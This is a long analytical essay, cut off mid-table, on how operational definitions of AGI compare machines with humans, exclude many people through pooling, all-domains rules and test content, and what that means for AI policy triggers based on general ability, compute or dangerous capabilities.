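# AGI definitions that exclude some humans, and what this means for AI policy triggers

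## What AGI definitions and policy triggers are for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Early users wanted to distinguish such a system from the "narrow" ones of the time, which each did one job, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that a vague term was good enough while every real system fell far short of every definition. Today's systems meet some definitions but not others. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he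 personally agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold.

Companies have written AGI into contracts, and some governments refer to it in official strategies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a change of definition could change how such policies apply. A trigger is a condition that, once met, starts a duty or consequence, such as a report, a safeguard, a pause or a payment. Applying an AGI trigger requires an operational definition, which specifies the tests or measurements that decide whether a system counts as AGI. Operational definitions of AGI nearly always compare the machine with people, and they often set a standard that a great many people could not meet.

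### The argument from people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", but it defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a standard that most children and many adults do not meet. Other definitions exclude even more people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No individual person comes near that standard. A good surgeon, for example, outperforms nearly everyone at surgery but hardly anyone at plumbing, translation or tax law.

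The puzzle can be set out in steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. According to definition D, nothing has general intelligence unless it meets requirement X.
3. Many people do not meet X.
4. So either D does not define general intelligence, or those people lack it.

Steps 2 and 3 alone force the choice in step 4. Step 1 then settles that choice against D, if "people" means each person and not just humankind as a whole.

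Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and count a score of 100% as AGI. One domain is auditory processing, which includes recognising speech and keeping a beat, so a deaf professor of mathematics cannot score 100%. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence, so the definition must be measuring something else, perhaps a full set of typical human abilities. Anyone can check other definitions the same way, by listing what each one requires, finding people who lack it, and asking whether those people lack general intelligence.

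*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, relies on step 1. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that humans are "paradigm examples" of general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates. Chen told Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California, that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do. The comment concludes that current language models have general intelligence, insofar as individual humans do.

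Some people reject step 1. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues on mathematical grounds that humans fail at large-scale arithmetic and satisfy no formal notion of generality, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison. Accepting this view avoids the argument. But if people are not generally intelligent, then "as generally intelligent as a person" doesn't describe a machine either, and the phrase refers to nothing in a contract or statute.

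### Sorting things and starting duties

Even if the argument succeeds against a definition, a law or contract that uses that definition may still work well. A definition is meant to classify things correctly. A policy trigger puts a duty into effect, so it works well if the duty falls on the right parties early enough to help, without overburdening them.

Eighteen is a poor definition of maturity, since many seventeen-year-olds have better judgement than many forty-year-olds, but it is a good voting age because anyone can check it on a birth certificate. Economists have a respectable definition of a recession, but it would make a poor trigger for a relief programme. The committee that dates American recessions usually announces the start months later, and relief that waited for the announcement would come too late for many of the people it was meant for.

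Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AGI to a recession because they think people can recognize a transformative AI system only in retrospect. A system's effects on the world depend on how people build it into firms and institutions over years. *AGI is not a milestone*, their article in AI Snake Oil, contrasts this with the atomic bomb, whose explosion had immediate effects and left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. They therefore consider a company's announcement of AGI "not an actionable event". The delay matters most for definitions that refer to economic impact. A definition based on test scores avoids it, since an examiner can run the tests on the day of release, but then somebody has to show that the scores predict something a policymaker cares about.

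A definition's purpose also determines which mistakes are tolerable. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes several purposes for a definition of AGI. Forecasters want a definition tied to measurable trends. People who only need a shared vocabulary can accept a vague one. A court or an expert panel needs a rule that independent evaluators would apply in the same way. A regulator who wants protection to start early can rationally accept a definition that sometimes triggers when it should not.

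Legal drafting has a similar distinction between a law's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") and its definitions ("AI means ..."). In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that a term belongs in the scope only if a good enough legal definition exists. He tests "AI" against six requirements, including precision and practicability, and finds that the term fails the most important ones. He also doubts that anyone can define AGI's generality precisely enough for law. He would rather name a capability that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

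### Three families of trigger

Triggers for advanced AI mostly belong to one of three families, according to what somebody has to measure.

General-ability triggers compare a system's overall competence with that of people. The best-known example is from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported that, under terms the companies announced on October 28, 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim. Six months later, on April 27, 2026, the companies switched to fixed dates, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A formal declaration in March would therefore have gone to the panel, but by the time Brockman spoke in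 September, the revenue share no longer depended on whether he was right.

Compute triggers are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. This amount, called training compute, is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips would take under twelve days. The threshold is a total number of operations, although the similar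 abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second.

Capability triggers pick out a specific task or kind of harm. A trigger is usually called a dangerous-capability threshold when the harm is serious and a developer has promised, or is required, to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both set levels for hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares them and finds that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, which is substantial help with large-scale attacks on defended targets. But OpenAI looks at what the model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at how much additional harm to expect, so one model could reach OpenAI's level and stay below Google DeepMind's.

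### Misses, false alarms and uneven profiles

Any trigger can produce a miss, which leaves out a system the rule should cover, or a false alarm, which covers a system it should not. Lawyers call these faults under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness. Schuett illustrates both with a law that defines AI as a system able to achieve goals. The law would needlessly cover game-playing programs, because they achieve goals. It would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though such a car needs regulating.

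The car also shows that competence and danger are different things, which is the main weakness of triggers based on general ability. For any one measure, raising the bar reduces false alarms but increases misses. A definition of AGI that most people would fail sets a high bar, so a trigger built on it would probably err towards misses. The number of misses depends on whether systems can do serious damage before they meet the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that dangerous capabilities, such as those in hacking or biology, may come before AGI, however it is defined.

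They can come first because AI systems have "jagged" profiles, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. On the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image of a "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that a single metric can hardly sum up what these systems can do.

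Human abilities are uneven too, and AI looks lopsided partly because we have made ourselves the standard, as Scientific American remarks. But the human pattern is familiar, and existing institutions have developed around it. Someone who can break into a bank's network can usually also remember what they did last week. A machine may be capable of only the break-in, and a trigger that also requires the memory will not be met. For the same reason, Toner expects long gaps between the dates on which AI satisfies different definitions of AGI. The choice of definition might shift a trigger by a few months if progress were smooth, but with jagged progress it could shift it by years.

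### What a drafter has to settle

Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Whoever drafts a policy trigger has to specify these, or someone with a stake in the answer will do it later.

The reference human in an AGI definition is the person or group whose performance sets the bar. That bar varies considerably between the median adult, the well-educated adult and the expert. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which already excludes everyone who has not.

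In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. When robots were slow to learn physical tasks, Mitchell notes, common definitions of AGI dropped them. An ability list, the set of human abilities that a system must match, can shrink or grow in this way without anyone announcing a change. A company that wants a particular verdict on whether a system is AGI can strongly influence that verdict if it also chooses the tasks.

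Whether a system meets an AGI definition can depend on how the definition combines scores from different domains. Suppose a system scores 100 in reasoning and 20 in memory, and the threshold is 50. Under an averaging rule, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, the system passes with 60. Under an all-domains rule, which requires meeting the threshold in every domain, it fails.

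A policy trigger based on a test score has to specify the software set-up and who runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, so it would have passed an 80% threshold only in the second. Timing also matters, because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but abilities can be measured only once there is a model to test, and economic effects appear later still.

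*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to settle the policy goal before choosing a threshold to suit it, and to keep a way to replace the metric. A false alarm does more harm when the threshold triggers heavier consequences. If the duty is to file a report, a wrongly covered developer loses some staff time, so a crude measure is good enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accordingly recommends compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A regulator who wants the power to halt a training run will need evidence about what the model can do.

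## Which humans AGI definitions use as the yardstick

Calling a machine "human-level" implies a comparison with some kind of person, and many AGI definitions say which kind, such as a "skilled adult" or a "well-educated adult". But the choice of tasks, the scoring rule and the test questions can each make the standard too high for a typical person of that description to meet. To identify the humans a definition actually uses as its yardstick, a reader has to work out who would pass.

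The two oldest AGI definitions use different humans as the yardstick. Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, discusses arms races, including the danger of military production that no longer needs people. Gubrud had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", as Burnell and colleagues quote him, and that could take over at almost any stage of an operation that now depends on human thought. The first condition mentions one brain, but the second covers the work of many people, since an army needs pilots, mechanics, surgeons and accountants, and no one person can do all of those jobs.

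Legg's phrase became the title of a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-edited. The book defines AGI as a system that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied complex problems, and learns to solve problems it didn't know about when it was built. This definition doesn't mention humans, and almost any adult and many children would meet it. But an examiner can't measure what counts as "reasonable". Other definitions usually avoid this vagueness by comparing the machine with people, and most of the exclusion results from that comparison.

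### Three sources of exclusion

Pooling takes abilities that belong to many different people and combines them into one standard. An all-domains rule requires a pass in everything at once. Item content shuts people out through test questions that depend on hearing or sight, on particular schooling, or on English. One definition can do all of this, and each problem has its own remedy, so it pays to tell them apart. Here are three invented people and their scores out of 100:

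| | Surgery | Plumbing | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Chloe | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Pooling sets the bar for each task at the best score anyone achieved, which is 90 in every column. Each person reaches that bar in only one task, so nobody passes all three. Using the median score instead lowers the bars to 20, 20 and 30. Ann just passes, but Ben is below the median in surgery and Chloe is below it in plumbing, so both still fail the all-domains rule. If the rule compares averages instead, the same medians give a bar of about 23, and everyone passes with an average of at least 40.

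If the translation test were oral and Chloe were deaf, her score would fall from 90 to 0 and her average to 10. She would fail under even the most lenient rule, though she would know just as much French.

### Standards taken from a whole workforce

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Humans" presumably means the people who already do each job, so the definition pools different people's abilities. Aguilera Briones credits the charter with a concrete comparison, the worker in an occupation, but finds it unclear which occupations count, how good the work must be, and how much supervision, money and time a system may use.

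"Most" softens the standard, since a system could fail at a large minority of work and still qualify. But the charter doesn't specify whether to count workers or occupations. If each worker counts once, many people could arguably do more than half of all jobs after a few weeks' training, because so many jobs are in shops, in offices and on assembly lines. That is much less plausible if each occupation counts once. Either way, the charter requires outperforming the people who hold those jobs, which a beginner rarely does.

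The charter's definition also leaves out work that the market doesn't pay for. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call this a value judgement, because it assumes that such work matters less. They describe two related tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. A person would get a low score on this test rather than fail it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months, which nearly every professional investor would fail to do.

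OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans" without specifying which humans or which tasks. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than its charter did.

Some definitions go further and require a machine to do anything a human can do. This could mean that the machine can do everything some particular person can, in which case matching one ordinary clerk would be enough. It could also mean that the machine can do every task that at least one person can do. The bar for each task would then be the best score of anyone alive, and a person would pass only by being the world's best, or tied for it, at everything. Most writers seem to mean the second reading, but a drafter who means the first can easily say so.

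Surveys of AI researchers have used a version of the stronger reading, defining "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This combines pooling with an all-domains rule. Because "machines" is plural, a thousand narrow systems might satisfy the definition together. That reading has the merit of comparing one workforce with another, but the definition then no longer describes a single generally intelligent system. Small changes in such wording matter a good deal. In figures that Aguilera Briones cites, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines beating workers at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

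### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues first published in 2023, grades systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (the range of tasks they cover). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the thresholds. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. "Emerging" lies below these grades and "Superhuman" above them. The framework also grades narrow systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which is a Virtuoso. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent AGI matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

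A percentile fixes in advance how many people fall short on each task. Half of skilled adults miss the Competent bar, and 99 in 100 miss the Virtuoso bar. Both bars are harder still for adults who aren't skilled. If "skilled" means having the skill being tested, the comparison group changes with the task, from chess players for chess to translators for translation. To be Competent at all the tasks, one person would have to reach at least the median of every group. This standard still pools the abilities of different people, though they are ordinary practitioners rather than champions.

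Morris and colleagues describe what a future set of tests for the framework should look like but don't specify one, so how many tasks a system may fail is undecided. They also leave out physical tasks, a choice that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "unexplained". This avoids excluding people who cannot move easily, but it also ignores what a good mechanic or dancer does best.

### Forecasting questions

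Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, needs definitions that an administrator can check, so its criteria are unusually concrete. One of its AGI questions required four things:

- reliably passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
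- a mathematics score at the 75th percentile of students taking the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

Many people can do each of these, but the same candidate has to do all four. Roughly three in four SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, and a blind person cannot play the game from its pictures.

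A harder question required assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari and solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It also required scoring at least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam (an all-domains rule) and 90% on average (an averaging rule). The exam also pools the knowledge of many different professions.

A later question replaced all this with a conversation test. Judges who are AI experts talk for at least two hours with the machine and with human participants, also AI experts, who try to prove they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of those participants. The yardstick is therefore the least convincing fifth of a group of AI experts. An ordinary person who spoke the judges' language would have a fair chance of passing, so this is the most inclusive of the three questions,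 though not the easiest for a machine.

### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ability list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human mental abilities. It draws on more than a century of research in which people took large batteries of mental tests and researchers used factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember shapes well, one underlying memory ability might explain both. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow abilities such as repeating a string of digits at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

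Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the objection to the theory that different causes can produce the same pattern of correlations, so factor analysis alone cannot show that a common ability exists. A separate concern is that a test that measures memory in people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They write that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests but might not do so for AI, which is one reason they give every domain the same 10% weight.

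| Domain (10% each) | Examples of what full marks involve |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Proficiency in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long English document |
| Mathematics | Competition algebra, multivariate calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | The 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns |
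| Working memory | Tracking a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once |
| Long-term memory storage | Reproducing a limerick after 48 hours |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute, and rarely inventing facts |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes mentally, generating images and short videos |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing noisy speech, keeping a beat |
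| Speed | Ten simple tasks, each at least as fast as the average well-educated adult |

The scheme is meant to test abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, "not a superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know. Video generation is an odd exception, because a candidate can earn points by producing a short clip of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can do without equipment. The scheme includes the task as a stand-in for imagination, while acknowledging that people often need tools to make complicated pictures. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, list native image generation among the abilities that humans lack.

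Most of the exclusion comes from the pass mark. The total is a sum, so if the pass mark is below 100%, a candidate can make up for a low score in one domain with higher scores in others. At 100%, a candidate needs full marks in every domain. The individual bars are also high. For science, history and social science, the bar is a 5, the top grade, on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. A 5 often puts a candidate in about the top 20% of those who take the exam.

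The ten speed tasks and six fluency tasks set the bar at the average or typical well-educated adult, so roughly half of the reference group falls short on each task. The paper acknowledges this in its list of limitations, which says that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the test, "rather than well-educated in the sense of having a college degree".

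The content of the test items excludes still more people. Someone who hears nothing would lose seven points for phonetics, transcription, rhythm and music, and two for auditory working memory. A blind person could lose up to fourteen points for visual processing and visual working memory. A novelist who writes only in Korean would lose the three points for English usage. The authors acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and suggest adapting the tests to other languages.

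If the pass mark were lowered to 90%, a deaf person who did perfectly on everything else could just pass, but so could a machine with full marks everywhere except long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. The authors warn that such a machine would suffer from a form of "amnesia". Because the total score cannot distinguish the two cases, they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

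### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also divide cognition into ten faculties, but they measure people before setting any threshold. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on these eight. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most humans can do.

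In their procedure, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training, and an independent party audits the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

The sample includes only adults who have finished upper secondary school, roughly an American high-school diploma, because real-world work draws on abilities that people usually develop through schooling. Early school-leavers could still pass, since passing requires a score rather than a diploma, but the restriction probably raises the median they would have to beat.

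Three profiles illustrate possible results. In the first, a system scores below the sample's median in at least one faculty, which the paper describes as showing "significant cognitive weaknesses". In the second, it scores above the median in all ten faculties. In the third, it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, and so matches almost anyone in the sample in every faculty. The figure's caption disagrees with the text on the third profile, describing a system that beats the sample's maximum. In a sample of 10,000, about 100 people are at or above the 99th percentile in a given faculty, and usually only one is at the maximum.

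The paper doesn't call any of these profiles AGI. If a drafter chose the second as the definition, the all-domains rule would account for nearly all the exclusions. Half the sample is below the median in any one faculty, and if the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it in all ten. The true share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

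The content of the test items disadvantages people less in this framework than in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to one footnote, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and according to others, mastery of any one language is enough. The framework treats processing speed as important but measures it separately from the ten faculties. A deaf or slow candidate could still lose marks if the test writers ignore these allowances.

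### Criteria for a usable definition

A definition can leave out most of humanity and still be easy to apply, so exclusion and usability need separate checks. For usability, Aguilera Briones grades definitions low, partial or high on five criteria, with the needs of a court or an expert panel in mind:

1. Competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result. "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", as he puts it.
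2. It requires breadth across different domains, and nobody can adjust the domains after seeing how a system performs.
3. It states whether the system has to act autonomously or may simply respond to prompts.
4. It specifies the standard of comparison, down to which humans and which tasks.
5. It keeps its meaning over time, so that old results remain interpretable after a revision.

An ungraded audit accompanies these and records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or appeal, and who may change the definition.

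Aguilera Briones grades several AGI definitions on five criteria, and none gets a high grade on all five. OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on every criterion. Levels of AGI gets "high" on breadth and autonomy and "partial" on the rest. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as the yardstick, gets "high" on testability, breadth and standard of comparison. The loose claim that a machine "outperforms humans" on many tasks gets the worst grades, with four lows, because whoever makes the claim can pick both the humans and the tasks. Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions alone, and says that independent raters still need to try the method.

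His rating of "high" for the well-educated adult is generous. The phrase makes clear which humans are meant, but full marks require mastery that many of them lack. Drafters who use the fourth criterion should apply it to a definition's pass mark and test items as well as its wording, as the table below does for the main definitions.

| Definition | Reference human | Tasks | Scoring rule | Who is left out, and by what |
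|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | "The human brain" | Essentially any operation that needs human intelligence | None stated | Every individual (pooling) |
| Legg and Goertzel's early usage | None | Varied complex problems, including new ones | None stated | Very few people |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", presumably the workers in each job | Economically valuable work | "Most", with no unit of counting | Every individual (pooling) |
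| "Every task" surveys | Human workers | Every task | All-domains | Every individual (pooling, all-domains rule) |
| Levels of AGI, Competent grade | Median skilled adult, task by task | Non-physical tasks, not yet listed | Open | People without middling skill in a wide range of fields (pooling) |
| Metaculus, harder question | Human participants in the Turing test; fixed marks elsewhere | Conversation, model-building, exams, programming | All-domains, plus an average for the exam | Nearly everyone (all three sources) |
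| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Well-educated adult"; in effect, someone with full marks | Ten cognitive domains | Sum of points, with AGI at 100% | Deaf and blind people, people without English, and many well-educated adults (all-domains rule, item content) |
| Burnell and colleagues, second profile | Median adult with upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | All-domains, above the median | Anyone at or below the median in a single faculty (all-domains rule) |

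## How many people would meet an AGI threshold

How many people would pass an all-domains rule depends on how strongly human abilities correlate. One such rule would require scoring above the human median in each of ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues offer this only as an illustrative profile, not as Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, but a regulator could easily adopt it as a definition.

### The arithmetic of ten medians

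If the ten abilities were unrelated and each adult had a 1 in 2 chance of passing each test, the chance of passing all ten would be 1 in 1,024, or about ten people in a town of 10,000 adults. If each person were instead equally good at all ten abilities, the same half of the town would pass every test.

Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, here from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in lockstep). When every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the answer is exactly 1 in 11. In the proof, each person gets eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Ten of them, U₁ to U₁₀, correspond to one ability each. The eleventh, V, is a handicap subtracted from all ten, so a person's score in ability i is Uᵢ − V.

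1. Uᵢ and V contribute equally to the variation in a score. Any two scores have V in common, so they share half their variation, which makes their correlation 0.5.
2. Uᵢ is as likely to be above V as below it, so the median score is zero.
3. A person is above the median in everything if all ten U's are larger than V. In other words, V has to be the smallest of the eleven numbers.
4. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

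The same reasoning gives 1 in 6 for five abilities and 1 in 21 for twenty. It also applies to rules that allow a few failures. V is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so a person is as likely to pass exactly three tests as exactly ten. AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that counts success on at least eight of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Those tasks are much harder than median bars, but the same counting rule can be applied to median bars. With correlations of 0.5, 3 people in 11 would then pass at least eight of ten tests, three times as many as would pass all ten.

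For other bars and correlations, the share who pass is an integral over the shared handicap:

P = ∫ φ(v) · [1 − Φ((c + √ρ · v) / √(1 − ρ))]ⁿ dv

Here n is the number of abilities, ρ is the correlation between each pair (below 1), and c is the bar, in standard deviations from the average. φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under it to the left of that point. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a person with handicap v passes one test. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that they pass all the tests, and the integral averages that chance over everyone's handicaps. The table uses ten abilities.

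| Bar in every ability | Unrelated abilities | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 60% pass | 75% pass | 95% pass |
| Median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 | 1 in 10 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the threshold were instead the median of people's average scores across the ten domains, half of all people would meet it, however strongly the scores were correlated. The fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11 is therefore due entirely to the rule that a person must pass in every domain.

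Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to the next. A system only just above every median would match a given person in all ten faculties only if that person were no better than about the median in any of them. If the correlation between faculties is 0.5, about 1 person in 11 meets that condition.

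### How strongly human abilities go together

*A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles that reported correlations among broad abilities such as quantitative and spatial reasoning. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains. The average correlation was 0.52 or 0.66, depending on the statistical model. With these values, the integral gives pass rates of about 10% and 15%.

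Those rates are probably a little high for actual test scores. Bryan and Mayer's *Broad Intelligences Technical Supplement* (2020) explains that the correlations are estimates for the underlying abilities, corrected for measurement error. Luck, tiredness and misread questions also affect actual scores, which weakens the correlations. If 80% of the variation in each score reflected real differences between people, a correlation of 0.52 would fall to about 0.42, and one of 0.66 to about 0.53. The pass rates would then be about 7% and 10%.

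In a real population, between 1 person in 15 and 1 in 6 would probably be above the median in all ten abilities. The exact case of 1 in 11 is a good approximation, and the coin-toss figure of 1 in 1,024 is far too low.

These correlations may not apply to DeepMind's framework. Many of the samples behind them are of schoolchildren. Nobody has published correlations for the framework's ten faculties, and some of these, such as social cognition, may be less closely tied to the rest. DeepMind's proposed sample also leaves out adults with little schooling, and correlations tend to be weaker in a group whose members are more alike. Weaker correlations would lower the pass rate.

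The pass rate also depends on how finely psychologists divide up the mind. Some editions of the widely used Wechsler IQ tests combine reasoning and visual processing in one score. Bryan and Mayer classed the combined score as one ability or the other, depending on which tasks contributed most to it. In one study it counted as visual because two visual tasks outweighed one reasoning task. If an AGI definition merged the two abilities, it would have nine bars instead of ten, and at a correlation of 0.5 the pass rate would rise only from 1 in 11 to 1 in 10. Splitting the ten domains into twenty would nearly halve the rate.

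The sixteen speed and fluency tasks in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues also raise this problem, though less obviously. The test's bar is the typical well-educated adult. If we treat that as the median and assume correlations of 0.5 between tasks, only 1 in 17 well-educated adults would pass all sixteen, and the test also covers chemistry and calculus.

### Low scores in healthy people

Lowering the bar to the 5th percentile, so that only a serious weakness counted as a failure, would still exclude many people. Although 95% of people would pass any given test, a quarter of the population would fail at least one of ten tests if the abilities had a correlation of 0.5, and 40% would if they were unrelated.

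Neuropsychologists face this problem when they test for brain damage, because a healthy patient who takes many tests has many chances to do badly. In 2004, Robert Heaton and colleagues published results from 1,189 neurologically normal adults who each took at least 25 tests. The researchers adjusted the scores for age, sex, race and education, but 87% of these adults still had at least one score more than one standard deviation below average, which some clinicians call impaired. At a stricter cutoff of two standard deviations, 28% had at least one low score. If 25 tests were unrelated, the expected figures would be about 99% and 44%, so correlation between tests reduces the number of people with a low score here too, but most people still have one at the one-standard-deviation cutoff.

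Laurence Binder, Grant Iverson and Brian Brooks reviewed such findings in 2009 and concluded that it is normal to get some abnormal scores in a long battery of tests. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* later reported that children and adolescents in the general population also frequently get one or more low scores. Educated people can get low scores too. *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability* (2013) advises clinicians to take schooling and IQ into account, partly to avoid false diagnoses in educated and intelligent people.

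*Within-Person Test Score Distributions* tested whether a healthy person's scores scatter around their own average in a bell curve. Across 30 measures, none of 327 healthy adults had an abnormally lopsided distribution, and at most 16 had an unusual number of extreme scores. So most people's worst result is the low end of an ordinary spread rather than an isolated deficit. That result tends to be lower the more abilities an examiner tests.

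Clinicians can respond by requiring more low scores before making a diagnosis. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* reports how many low scores are common among healthy older people at six different cutoffs, on tests used to assess Alzheimer's disease. A lenient cutoff, such as the 25th percentile, identifies more people who are impaired but also flags many healthy people, so a diagnosis should require more low scores. An all-domains AGI rule makes no such allowance, because a single low score is enough to miss the threshold.

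### The average airman

The best-known demonstration of this arithmetic concerns bodies. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to warn engineers against designing equipment for an average man. He chose ten dimensions useful for making clothes and counted a man as average if he was within about three tenths of a standard deviation of the mean. That took in roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men on most dimensions. Then he eliminated everyone who missed, one dimension at a time:

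| After checking | Men left |
|---|---|
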